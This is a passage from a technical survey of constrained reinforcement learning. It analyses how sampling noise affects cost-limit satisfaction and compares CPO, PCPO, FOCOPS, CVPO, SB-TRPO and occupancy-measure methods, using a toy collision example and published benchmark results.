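The limit is 0.0217 above the true cost, or about 0.47 standard errors. Under a normal approximation, the estimated cost exceeds the limit with probability 0.32. An exact binomial calculation, for 33 or more collisions in 100 episodes, gives 0.28. The agent therefore mistakes a feasible policy for an infeasible one about three times in ten.

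To cut this to one in twenty, the gap of 0.0217 has to be 1.645 standard errors, which requires

n = 1.645² × 0.2983 × 0.7017/0.0217² ≈ 1,200 episodes.

The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the policy's expected cost and the limit. This makes feasibility hard to confirm, because the best feasible policy is often exactly at the limit, where no number of episodes is enough. When NOVA solved this problem with exact costs, its second update reached θ = 1.393. Confirming with the same confidence that this policy is feasible would take about 350,000 episodes.

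The opposite mistake, accepting a policy that breaks the limit, is the dangerous one. At θ = 1.3 the true cost is 0.337, which is over the limit, but the policy still passes in about 40% of 100-episode batches because they contain 32 collisions or fewer.

Errors in these estimates carry over to the surrogate built from them. NOVA's feasibility guarantee requires a surrogate that is never below the true constraint function, and an upper bound on the cost of one sample doesn't ensure this. If a single run at θ = 1.5 ends without a collision, 0 is a valid upper bound on that run's cost, but the expected cost is still 0.298. Averaging many runs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a batch of 100 runs at θ = 1.5, 25 or fewer end in a collision about one time in six. If 25 do, the estimated cost is 0.25, and the policy gradient formula applied to the same runs gives a slope of −0.159.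 With L = 0.25, the surrogate then allows every θ down to 1.154, where the true cost is 0.365. With the exact cost and slope, it would allow θ only down to 1.393.

In MM with a sampled objective, the averaged surrogate can also fall below the true function. The convergence proof only requires the error to vanish eventually, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within the cost limit during training.

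### Optimising against a noisy limit

The error rates so far are for a policy picked before looking at the data. An optimiser picks its policy because of the data, which makes matters worse. Suppose that the reward favours going right, so that smaller values of θ are better. The agent tests six policies, θ = 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.5, with 100 fresh episodes each, and adopts the smallest θ whose estimated cost is within the limit. The first four of these are infeasible:

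| θ | True expected cost | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.393 | 8% |
| 1.1 | 0.375 | 15% |
| 1.2 | 0.356 | 26% |
| 1.3 | 0.337 | 41% |

The chance that all four fail is 0.92 × 0.85 × 0.74 × 0.59, or about 34%, so the agent adopts an infeasible policy about two times in three, even though each candidate alone would pass less than half the time. More candidates would make this more likely. The agent can't detect the problem from the adopted policy's estimate, because it only adopts policies whose estimates are below the limit. It has to run the policy again to find out its true expected cost.

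A gradient method doesn't compare candidates in this way, but it has the same bias. It moves towards higher reward until the estimated cost reaches the limit, and it goes furthest when that estimate is too low.

### SQP with sampled constraints

*Sequential Quadratic Optimization for Solving Expectation Equality Constrained Stochastic Optimization Problems* (Shen, Zeng and Zhou, 2025) extends stochastic SQP to constraints of the form E[C(x, ω)] = 0. The subproblem has the same form as before, but c and J are now estimates too.

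The main difficulty is that noise in the Jacobian estimate biases the step. With one variable and one constraint, the step is −c/J, where c is the constraint's value and J is its derivative. If c is exactly 0.1 and J is 1, the correct step is −0.1. Suppose the estimate of J is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The estimate is right on average, but the step is then −0.2 or −0.067, which averages −0.133, a third too long. Under independence assumptions, Shen and colleagues show that the bias is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the Jacobian estimates. Smaller steps alone can't remove it, so the estimates have to improve.

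Their convergence theorem makes several demands:

- The estimates of the objective's gradient, of c and of J are all correct on average, and the estimate of J is independent of the other two.
- Their variances shrink at least as fast as the square of the step-size parameter β.
- The singular values of J, and of every estimate of J, stay above a fixed positive number.
- The merit parameter τ settles at a small enough positive value. Shen and colleagues argue that this usually happens.

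If β shrinks at a suitable rate, the expected violation of the stationarity conditions, including the constraint, gets arbitrarily close to zero during the run. If β is constant, the method only reaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point, and more accurate estimates make that neighbourhood smaller.

Meeting the second demand takes many samples. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so if β shrinks like 1/k, the batch for update k has to grow like k². An agent that starts with one run per update would need a million runs for its thousandth update.

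The third demand is hard to guarantee from data. In the pillar problem, the policy gradient estimate of the slope is zero whenever a batch contains no collision, which leaves the SQP step undefined. At θ = 1.5, this happens in about 3% of batches of ten runs. Practical methods would normally estimate the cost and its slope from the same runs, but the independence condition rules this out.

The theorem also covers only equalities, whereas a cost limit is an inequality. The usual way to convert the inequality is to write D(θ) + s² = D0 with an extra variable s, but the theorem assumes that the constraint function is bounded everywhere, and s² is not. *A Noise Tolerant SQP Algorithm for Inequality Constrained Optimization* (2026) handles noisy inequalities, but it assumes that fixed constants bound the errors, which suits measurement or rounding errors better than sampling. An average of 100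 pillar runs is usually within 0.1 of the true value, but the only error bound that always holds at θ = 1.5 is about 0.7, which is too large to be useful when the limit is 0.32.

Penalty methods add the constraint violation to the objective instead of solving a constrained subproblem. *MoSSP* (2026) describes a penalty method for expected-value inequalities that needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples to get near a point satisfying the stationarity conditions to within ε. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by 64.

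### Fixing the sample in advance

Another approach, sample average approximation (SAA), removes the randomness before optimising. It draws N samples once, replaces each expectation with the average over them, and solves the resulting deterministic problem. The constraint in this new problem can be evaluated exactly, so one can in principle use a method like NOVA if the sampled functions are smooth.

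Sample average approximation (SAA) takes a lot of computation because each evaluation uses all N samples, and N has to be large. The averaged problem is also usually no more convex than the original. Yang and colleagues remark that finding its global optimum may be impossible when the objective is nonconvex, and that people therefore generally use SAA for convex problems.

A solution that is feasible for the sample may also be infeasible in reality. Suppose the pillar agent may only use positive θ, while the reward favours going right. The SAA solution is then close to the point where the sampled collision rate is 0.32, and the true rate there is above 0.32 about half the time. A larger N makes the excess smaller but no less frequent. *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Programming with Equality Constraints* (2022) looks for conditions under which the sampled problem is feasible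 once N is large enough and its solutions approach the true optimum as N grows, but this guarantees nothing for a particular N.

A safety margin helps when N is finite. In *On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse*, Chen and Luedtke (2019) study problems in which a first decision may leave no feasible second decision. They "pad" the sampled problem and show in two cases that its solutions then avoid this with high confidence. The analogous change for the pillar agent is to lower the limit. With 1,200 runs, lowering it by 0.022 means that a given policy whose true cost is exactly 0.32 passes only one time in twenty. The margin has to be larger if the optimiser compares many policies, but a larger margin also rules out more safe policies.

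### When the policy changes the samples

All of this theory was developed for randomness that the decision doesn't affect. For example, a radio channel fades in the same way whatever power the users choose. Once a user has measured the channel, they can calculate what every other power setting would have achieved, so one draw of ξ gives a whole function of x. SAA and the upper bounds in stochastic MM both rely on this.

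In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the samples, so changing θ changes the distribution of runs, and the old sample no longer represents it. A run of the pillar agent at θ = 1.5 shows whether that run ended in a collision, but not whether the agent would have collided at θ = 1.3. Pooling runs from different values of θ can therefore hide a violation. If the agent makes 100 runs at θ = 2, where D is 0.210, and then 100 at θ = 1.3, where D is 0.337, the expected collision rate over all 200 is 0.273, which is within the limit even though the current policy violates it.

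With a simulator, the agent can get around this by reusing random numbers, though a robot in a real factory can't replay the same random events. In the pillar problem, the agent could fix two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each run and choose "left" whenever the number is below p. Each pair then gives an outcome for every θ, so SAA is possible again. But the estimated collision rate becomes a step function of p, with jumps where p passes one of the numbers. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so local surrogates built from gradients don't work.

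Sampling noise does less harm to methods that use each sample only at the θ where it was drawn. The policy gradient theorem gives estimates of ∇J and ∇D that are correct on average at the current θ, so fresh runs can meet that part of Shen and colleagues' conditions. But the agent then has to collect a new and larger batch for every update, and can't reuse the old ones.

The agent can reuse old runs by weighting each run's cost by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The weighted average is correct in expectation as long as the old policy could have produced every run that the new one can. But each weight is a product over all the steps in the run. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each action in a 100-step run, that run's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. The weights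 stay close to 1 only if the new policy stays close to the old one.

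## Trust-region policy updates with a linearised cost constraint

To predict a new policy's cost from old runs, an agent can weight each run by how much more likely it is under the new policy, but in runs of 100 steps these weights become unusable. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) instead weights each action separately and treats the new policy as if it visited the same states as the old one. The theory behind CPO is mainly a bound on the error this assumption introduces.

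### How much two policies' costs can differ

For the current policy π, let V(s) be the expected cumulative cost of following π from state s. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the extra cost of taking action a there instead of choosing as π does. For any other policy π′,

D(π′) − D(π) = E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ),

where E averages over the states that π′ visits, with later visits discounted, and over the actions that π′ takes in them. This equation is exact, but the agent has no sample of those states until it runs π′. CPO averages over the states that π visits instead, which gives the surrogate cost

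D̃(π′) = D(π) + E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ), with states from π and actions from π′.

The agent can estimate the surrogate from runs of π by multiplying each advantage by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), a single ratio instead of a product of 100 ratios. At π′ = π, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true cost.

The bound on the error takes three steps:

1. The discounted state distributions of π and π′ differ, in the sum of absolute differences, by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities.
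2. Let ε be the largest value, over all states, of the absolute average advantage of the actions that π′ takes. Swapping one state distribution for the other changes the average advantage by at most ε times the difference in step 1, and the formula for the cost then divides by 1 − γ.
3. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). If the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average distance is therefore at most √(δ/2).

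Together these give

D(π′) ≤ D̃(π′) + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

In the pillar problem γ is 1, so the bound is infinite, but the surrogate is just 2p(1 − p) + 2(1 − 2p)(p′ − p). This is the same tangent in p that is a valid upper bound in NOVA. In general, the surrogate can be above or below the true cost.

### Penalty or trust region

Achiam and colleagues first describe a cautious update that adds β√KL to the surrogate cost and requires the sum to stay below D0. Because β is large enough to cover the surrogate's error, the sum is an upper bound on the true cost, and it equals the true cost at the current policy. By the same argument as for NOVA, if the first policy is feasible and the agent knows the expectations exactly, every later policy is feasible too.

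The trouble is that β has to be √2·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², which is about 14,000 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. If the current policy's cost is 1 below the limit, a new policy with the same surrogate cost could then differ from the current one by a KL divergence of only about 5 × 10⁻⁹. If β is fixed, the square root also has a kink at the current policy, so the bound fails NOVA's requirement that it have the same gradient as the cost there. The update may then leave a policy exactly at the limit unchanged, even when better feasible policies are close by.

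CPO drops the penalty and limits the divergence directly:

maximise the surrogate reward subject to D̃(π′) ≤ D0 and average KL ≤ δ.

Since the solution satisfies D̃ ≤ D0, its true cost is at most

D0 + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where D0 is the cost limit, δ the size of the trust region, γ the discount factor and ε the largest average cost advantage defined above. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess over the limit is about 1,400ε. If no single step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. In their own experiments Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, which raises the multiple to about 5,600, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. ε does shrink as the new policy approaches the old one, but it is a maximum over all states, including states that the agent has never visited, so runs can't reveal it.

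The excess doesn't build up over training. Each update starts from the current policy's own cost, so the hundredth policy has the same form of bound as the first. A matching result limits how much reward an update can lose. For CPO, this result requires the current policy to be feasible, because the proof compares the update with leaving the policy unchanged.

Achiam and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in their abstract, which the bound supports. But in their discussion of earlier work, they say that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", which is more than they prove for CPO.

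### The problem that the program solves

Even this update is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, because the surrogates and the KL divergence are complicated functions of θ. CPO therefore approximates them once more. Writing x for the change in θ, it solves

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g is the gradient of the expected reward, b is the gradient of the expected cost, and c = D(θ) − D0 is the current constraint violation, which is negative when the expected cost is below the limit D0. H contains the second derivatives of the KL divergence. The divergence needs a quadratic approximation because its value and gradient are both zero at x = 0, so a linear approximation would be zero everywhere. The allowed x form the intersection of a half-space and an ellipsoid, which is convex even if the true allowed set is not.

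The subproblem has as many unknowns as the network has weights. Its dual has two, a multiplier λ for the trust region and a multiplier ν for the cost limit, and the solution is

x = (1/λ)·H⁻¹(g − νb).

If the best step for reward satisfies the linearised limit, ν is zero. Otherwise ν is just large enough to make the step meet the limit. Achiam and colleagues give formulas for both multipliers when there is one cost, and they calculate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids inverting H. Lagrangian methods instead keep ν from one update to the next and adjust it gradually.

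Because the approximations are imprecise, CPO then checks the proposed step with a line search, shortening it until the sample estimates of the surrogate cost and the divergence are both within their limits. This works when the current policy is strictly within the cost limit, since a short enough step changes almost nothing. It may fail when the current policy is infeasible, because shortening the step leads back to a policy that breaks the limit. The line search can then apply only a weaker test, such as whether the surrogate cost has fallen.

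The half-space and the ellipsoid may also fail to overlap. This happens when c is positive and c² > 2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b, meaning that the policy is further over the limit than one step can correct. CPO then takes a recovery step,

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b))·H⁻¹b,

which lowers the linearised cost as much as the trust region allows and ignores the reward.

The worst-case bound does not cover this procedure. The bound assumes that the exact update has a solution and that the agent finds it, but the program estimates g, b, c and H, linearises the surrogates and sometimes takes a different kind of step. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists sampling, the Taylor approximations and the conjugate gradient method as sources of error in CPO.

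Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety factor. They add to the cost of each state a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and constrain the total. They also found that a standard way of estimating the cost advantages badly overestimated the slope b in their higher-dimensional tasks. This makes a small step look sufficient to reduce the cost, and they report that CPO took unsafe steps until they changed how they estimated the advantages.

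### CPO on the pillar problem

For the pillar agent, H is p(1 − p), so with δ = 0.01 the approximate trust region allows a change in θ of up to √(0.02/(p(1 − p))). Assume that the reward favours going right, so that smaller θ is better, and that the agent knows its costs exactly.

At θ = 2, the expected cost is 0.210 and the trust region is the tighter limit, so the first proposal is θ = 1.564. The line search rejects this step because its actual KL divergence is about 0.012, slightly more than δ. If the line search shortens each rejected step by a fifth, the agent moves to 1.651. The linearised cost limit sets the second proposal, θ = 1.379, where the true cost is 0.3215, slightly too high. The line search rejects this step too, because the surrogate it checks is 0.325, and the shortened step takes the agent to 1.433, where the cost is 0.311. Later updates approach the edge of the gap at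 1.386 and go no further, because the gap is 2.77 wide and the trust region near the edge allows steps of about 0.35.

At θ = 1 the agent starts out infeasible, with a cost of 0.393, which is 0.073 over the limit. The slope is −0.182, so the linearised constraint requires a step of 0.073/0.182, or about 0.40, but the trust region allows only about 0.32, so no step satisfies both. The exact update has no solution either, because its surrogate requires θ to be at least 1.452, while a KL divergence of 0.01 permits at most 1.338. The worst-case bound therefore gives no assurance about this update.

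The recovery step moves θ to 1.319 and lowers the cost to 0.333. Meeting the linearised limit from there takes a step of only 0.067, well within the trust region, so the next proposed θ is 1.386, with a true cost of 0.32001. The surrogate cost at that point is 0.3203, and every shorter step gives a higher one, so the line search has to accept a small excess over the limit. Recovery took one update because the agent started where the slope of the cost was nonzero. At θ = 0 the slope is zero, and the formula for the recovery step divides by zero.

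With sampled costs, CPO may fail to take a recovery step when one is needed. Suppose it estimates both the cost and the slope at θ = 1 from the same 100 runs. If 37 or fewer of them end in a collision, which happens in about a third of batches, the estimated subproblem is feasible and CPO takes an ordinary step. In about 5% of batches, 31 or fewer runs end in a collision, so the estimated cost is below the limit and the update moves the agent to the right, towards more collisions.

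Achiam and colleagues nevertheless got good results with far larger batches. They trained networks with thousands of weights to control simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, using 50,000 or 100,000 time steps per update and five or ten random seeds. One task was to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there, while a Lagrangian method overshot during training before settling. When a fixed penalty replaced the limit, the results depended heavily on the penalty's weight. In one ant task, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the agents never learned to earn reward. Most of the plots of these results show the enlarged cost, which includes the safety factor, though a separate comparison found that CPO nearly met the original limit without that factor.

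### Projecting onto the limit

The recovery step sacrifices reward. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for it by splitting the update in two. The algorithm, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward inside the trust region, ignoring the cost limit. It then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised limit, measured by either ordinary distance in θ or the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence.

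The second step has a solution whenever the cost gradient is nonzero, because a half-space always has a nearest point, but that point may lie outside the trust region. From θ = 1, the pillar agent's reward step moves θ in the wrong direction, to 0.68, and the projection then moves it to 1.403. This update lowers the cost to 0.317, which is feasible, but the KL divergence from the old policy is 0.014, above the trust region's limit of 0.01.

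That overshoot appears in the theory. For a feasible policy, Yang and colleagues derive the same worst-case cost as for CPO. For an infeasible one, δ in the formula becomes δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b), so the guarantee on the next policy's cost weakens as the current policy's violation grows. The added term is the squared KL-based distance to the linearised limit, with the same factor of ½ as in the trust region. For the pillar agent it is about 0.016, which brings the total to about 0.026.

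PCPO also has a convergence analysis, which CPO lacks. It shows that the two kinds of projection can converge to different stationary points, at rates that depend on the largest and smallest singular values of H. But the analysis assumes a closed convex constraint set and no sampling error, so it belongs in the top left cell of the grid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the real set may be nonconvex but argue that a linear approximation is accurate enough when δ is small. That is reasonable for a single update, but it doesn't establish where a long sequence of updates will end.

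In the PCPO paper's experiments, with five runs on each of several robot and traffic-control tasks, PCPO averaged 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues remarked the same year that PCPO's results did not consistently beat CPO's.

### Choosing the policy before the parameters

CPO's surrogate is complicated as a function of θ but simple as a function of the action probabilities. D̃ is linear in them and the KL divergence is convex, so before any second approximation the update is already a convex problem, provided the agent may choose any probabilities it likes in each state. FOCOPS, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, starts from this observation. For a feasible current policy, the best unrestricted policy is

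π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)·exp[(Aᵣ(s, a) − νA(s, a))/λ],

where Aᵣ is the advantage for reward. Actions that bring more reward than usual become likelier, and actions that cost more than usual become rarer, with ν setting the exchange rate and λ the size of the change.

A network usually can't reproduce π* exactly, so FOCOPS trains it by gradient descent to minimise the KL divergence between the two, using states from the current runs. This avoids both the linearised constraint and the matrix H. However, the cost bound, which has the same form as CPO's, applies to π*, not to the trained network.

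The pillar problem shows how much can be lost when the one-parameter agent is fitted to an unrestricted policy. An unrestricted policy can favour repeating its first choice, which the one-parameter agent can't do, and at θ = 1 this freedom makes the update feasible. A policy of the form above that ignores reward and uses nearly all of the trust region has a true cost of about 0.301, below the limit of 0.32. The one-parameter agent that matches it most closely has θ = 1.189 and a cost of 0.358, which is lower than its original 0.393 but still above the limit.

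In the version Zhang and colleagues ran, even π* is approximate. Calculating the right λ and ν is impractical in large problems, so they keep λ fixed at a tuned value and raise ν a little whenever the current policy's cost exceeds the limit. FOCOPS therefore has no separate recovery step. The penalty on cost grows with each update until the policy is feasible again, much as in a Lagrangian method. In one of their test problems, a swimming robot's policy started out infeasible and its cost fell to roughly the limit.

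The main FOCOPS experiment covered six simulated robots with speed limits, each trained with ten random seeds. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six, averaging 2,486 against 1,040 on the walking robot Walker2d. CPO's average final cost was below the limit on every robot, while FOCOPS's average was slightly above it on two, by 3% for the swimmer and 0.2% for the simulated cheetah. The experiment is a fair test of CPO on the problem it was built for, a positive limit on average cost, and was run by researchers promoting a rival method.

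Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) derive almost the same two steps from probability theory in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They ask which actions an agent probably took, given that it then earned a high reward and kept its cost within the limit. The first step of their algorithm, CVPO, finds a distribution over actions that maximises reward subject to the cost limit and a KL limit. This distribution is again the old policy multiplied by an exponential of reward minus weighted cost. The second step trains the network to imitate it by supervised learning, within another trust region.

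CVPO differs from FOCOPS mainly in that it solves for both multipliers at each update, which is a convex problem in two variables, and learns from stored experience rather than only from fresh runs. Liu and colleagues report that it needed up to 1,000 times fewer samples than methods that use only fresh runs. They call the first step convex, which is true if the distribution of states stays fixed while the action probabilities change, the same simplification as in CPO. They also assume that some distribution strictly inside the trust region meets the cost limit. One does at θ = 1 in the pillar problem, but there might be none for an agent further over the limit. They claim a worst-case bound on violations and a guarantee that the policy can return to the feasible region, both of which depend on the second trust region.

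### Tests with a cost limit of zero

A recent test is much less favourable to CPO and its successors. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that the limit on average cost should be zero when every cost is a collision. They compared their method with ten others on seven tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems in which agents incur a cost for touching hazards or exceeding speed limits. Each method trained for 20 million time steps with five random seeds. The table gives the average reward and average cost per episode at the end of training. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

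| Task | SB-TRPO (reward / cost) | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 12 / 4.4 | 8.4 / 3.9 |
| Point Push | 0.43 / 8.0 | −1.6 / 5.8 | −1.4 / 14 | −0.29 / 35 |
| Car Push | 0.53 / 14 | −1.4 / 4.2 | −0.58 / 17 | 0.07 / 35 |
| Point Goal | 2.4 / 18 | −1.5 / 9.3 | −1.6 / 18 | 6.5 / 88 |
| Car Goal | 2.1 / 18 | −0.89 / 13 | −0.95 / 17 | 6.0 / 86 |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 / 0.0003 | 880 / 0 | 750 / 3.9 | 970 / 0.09 |
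| Swimmer Velocity | 49 / 0.87 | −3.8 / 0.02 | −8.2 / 73 | 20 / 3.0 |

CPO kept costs low but earned negative reward on five of the seven tasks. Wagner and colleagues report that the CPO agent in the Car Goal videos tended to stay away from the area containing the goal and the hazards, which is safe but doesn't complete the task. PCPO had a higher cost than CPO on every task, the reverse of what its inventors found in 2020. Of the four methods in the table, FOCOPS collected the most reward on the two Goal tasks, but it ran into hazards constantly. None of the methods, including SB-TRPO, came near zero cost on the Push and Goal tasks. In Point Goal, 68% of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations, compared with 86% for CPO and 34% for FOCOPS.

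CPO's recovery step plausibly explains its poor rewards. When costs are never negative and the limit is zero, no policy can have an expected cost strictly below the limit, so the Slater condition fails. A stochastic policy will almost always have a small positive cost, so CPO may keep trying to recover. Wagner and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The angles between CPO's updates and the reward gradient were mostly around 90° or more, so the typical update left reward roughly unchanged or reduced it.

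At each update, SB-TRPO calculates the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows and requires only a fraction of it, 75% in the main experiments. It uses the rest of the step to increase reward. In practice, it calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then combines them in the proportion that meets this requirement. The pure cost step always meets it, so the method needs no separate recovery phase. With the fraction set to 100%, the idealised update becomes CPO with a cost limit of zero.

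The comparison has weaknesses. The inventors of one method ran the comparison and chose that method's fraction after a small search, while the other methods used a public library's default settings with the limit changed to zero. With five seeds, some averages are very uncertain. For example, CPO's cost of 0.98 on Car Circle has a standard deviation of 6.63. Most importantly, CPO was not designed for a limit of zero.

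Wagner and colleagues reran some methods with a cost limit of 15 on four of the tasks. They scored each by its "safe reward", which counts any episode with a violation as zero. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, while its share of violation-free episodes fell from 99% to 54%. On Point Goal, its safe reward rose from −1.3 to 0.29 and the share fell from 86% to 69%. On Swimmer Velocity, almost every episode contained a violation at this limit. Because a limit of 15 permits violations, these shares are not evidence that CPO exceeded it. Average cost would show whether it did, but the scores don't include it.

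The results of Zhang and colleagues are therefore more relevant to average costs with a positive limit, and CPO worked as intended in that setting. When collisions must never happen, the 2025 results suggest that CPO tends to produce overly cautious agents and FOCOPS reckless ones.

### Where the sequence of policies ends up

CPO and its successors can run on constraints that are both sampled and nonconvex, but the theoretical results for CPO, FOCOPS, PCPO and CVPO do not guarantee convergence under such constraints. Achiam and colleagues' results for CPO concern single updates and do not imply that the policies approach a stationary point. The theory of FOCOPS also concerns single updates, and PCPO's convergence analysis requires a convex set. For CVPO, Liu and colleagues list guarantees on the optimality of its first step, the bound on violations and the return to feasibility, but not on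 convergence to a stationary point of the CMDP.

An example by Wagner and colleagues shows that when the cost limit is zero, even an idealised CPO with nothing to estimate can fail to reach the best policy. An agent in a first state can take a route to a second state, where one action is safe and earns a reward and the other is costly. The best policy takes the route and then the safe action. If the agent starts with some probability of choosing the costly action, taking the route more often would raise the expected cost. CPO therefore never increases the probability of taking the route, even if its updates make the costly action rarer. An agent that starts out taking the route half the time can never earn more than half of the best possible reward.

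SB-TRPO avoids this trap in theory, because its partial demand for cost reduction lets the agent take the costly action less often without abandoning the route. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that its idealised update drives the cost to the lowest achievable value and the reward to the highest value compatible with that cost. This is stronger than stationarity, but the theorem assumes exact costs and lets the agent choose any policy. For the gradient-based version they ran, they prove only that, with exact gradients, a sufficiently small step reduces the cost, and that it doesn't reduce the reward if the reward gradient and the cost-reducing step are at most 90° apart.

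The pillar agent shows why the stronger theorem doesn't extend to restricted policies. The theorem's proof mixes the current policy with the best one, so that the new policy visits each state and takes each action with a weighted average of their frequencies. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in those frequencies, so the mixture's cost lies between the costs of the two policies. A mixture of an agent that always goes left and one that always goes right would follow each course half the time and never collide. The one-parameter agent can't represent that mixture, and at θ = 0, halfway between the two, it collides half the time.

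## Constraints that are convex in how often the policy visits each state

Expected reward and expected cost are linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Wagner and colleagues needed this fact for only one step of a proof, but it also means that the CMDP becomes a convex problem, with no approximation needed, if these frequencies replace θ as the variables.

### The linear program

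A policy's occupancy measure gives the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a:

q(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Each of those visits incurs a cost of d(s, a), so the expected cost is D = Σ q(s, a)·d(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs. The expected reward has the same form.

Not every list of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere else. The frequencies must therefore satisfy one flow equation for each state s,

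Σₐ q(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′)·q(s′, a′),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the second sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. These equations are linear too, so the CMDP becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ q(s, a)·r(s, a) subject to Σ q(s, a)·d(s, a) ≤ D0, the flow equations, and q ≥ 0.

As Ding and colleagues explain, the solution also gives the policy. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability q(s, a) divided by the sum of q(s, a') over all actions a'.

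Suppose an agent chooses once between a shortcut, which gives a reward of 10 but always ends in a collision with a cost of 1, and a detour, which gives a reward of 4 and has no cost. If the expected cost may be at most 0.32, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.32, for an expected reward of 0.32 × 10 + 0.68 × 4 = 5.92. Always taking the detour gives only 4, and always taking the shortcut breaks the limit. The best policy for a CMDP is generally random in this way, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. Its expected cost also tends to equal the limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if every unconstrained optimum breaks the limit, every constrained optimum lies exactly on it.

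### One task, two descriptions

Suppose the pillar agent can remember its first choice. It then has three states (the start, after a "left" and after a "right") and six frequencies. The expected cost is the frequency of going right after a "left" plus the frequency of going left after a "right".

Averaging the visit frequencies of a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right gives the mixture that never collides. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that goes left with probability 0.5 regardless of what it did before, so it collides half the time. The same cost limit is therefore convex in the visit frequencies but nonconvex in the action probabilities.

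The one-parameter agent has no memory, but it can act as if it did by randomising once per episode. Suppose it tosses a coin before each episode to pick θ = 4 or θ = −4, and uses that value for both choices. Each value has an expected cost of about 0.035, so the mixture does too. The mixture behaves like an agent that remembers its first choice and repeats it 96.5% of the time. Averaging the two parameters instead gives θ = 0 and an expected cost of 0.5. Tossing the coin again before the second choice also gives 0.5, because the two choices are then independent.

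No single θ can reproduce the mixture, because the frequencies that the one-parameter agent can achieve form a curve inside the convex set of all occupancy measures, and the mixture lies off that curve, on the straight line between two of its points. Similarly, the frequencies that a neural network can achieve generally form a curved surface with many more dimensions, so a linear program over all frequencies may return a policy that the network can't represent.

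The linear program is also hard to use in practice because it needs the transition probabilities P, which the agent usually doesn't know, and a variable for every state-action pair. Yu and colleagues therefore consider it feasible only when one can list all the pairs. A robot arm with six joints, each measured to one part in a hundred, already has 10¹² positions.

Other restrictions on the policy can destroy convexity even in small problems:

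- *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that the set of occupancy measures is nonconvex if the agent may not randomise.
- *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) finds the same when one policy has to serve several possible environments. The agent must then act identically in a given state whichever environment it is in, much as the pillar agent must act identically whatever its first choice was.

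### ApproPO

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, by Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), avoids the curved surface by outputting the mixture of policies itself. At each step the agent records a vector z of measurements, such as whether it hit a rock and which cell it is in. The goal is to find a mixture whose expected discounted total of z lies in a convex target set C. An ordinary cost limit is the special case in which C is a half-space.

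The algorithm, ApproPO, relies on a geometric fact. If a point lies outside a convex set, its distance from the set is the furthest that it sticks out in any one direction. ApproPO searches for that direction while it trains policies to pull back from it:

1. An online learner picks a direction λ, which assigns a weight to each measurement.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the single reward −λ·z.
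3. ApproPO runs this policy and averages its measurements to get an estimate ẑ.
4. The online learner adds a multiple of ẑ to λ, which raises the weight on whatever the policy did too much of, and projects the result back onto the permitted directions.

After T rounds, the algorithm outputs a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random before each episode. The basic version requires C to be a cone, a set that contains every nonnegative multiple of its points. Miryoosefi and colleagues turn any other bounded convex set into a cone by adding a constant measurement.

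The online learner uses gradient descent, whose average result over T rounds falls short of the best fixed direction by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. The best fixed direction is the one that gives the mixture's distance from C. If the reinforcement learner's rewards come within ε₀ of the best possible and each estimate ẑ is within ε₁ of the truth, the mixture's distance from C is at most

(smallest achievable distance) + (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁,

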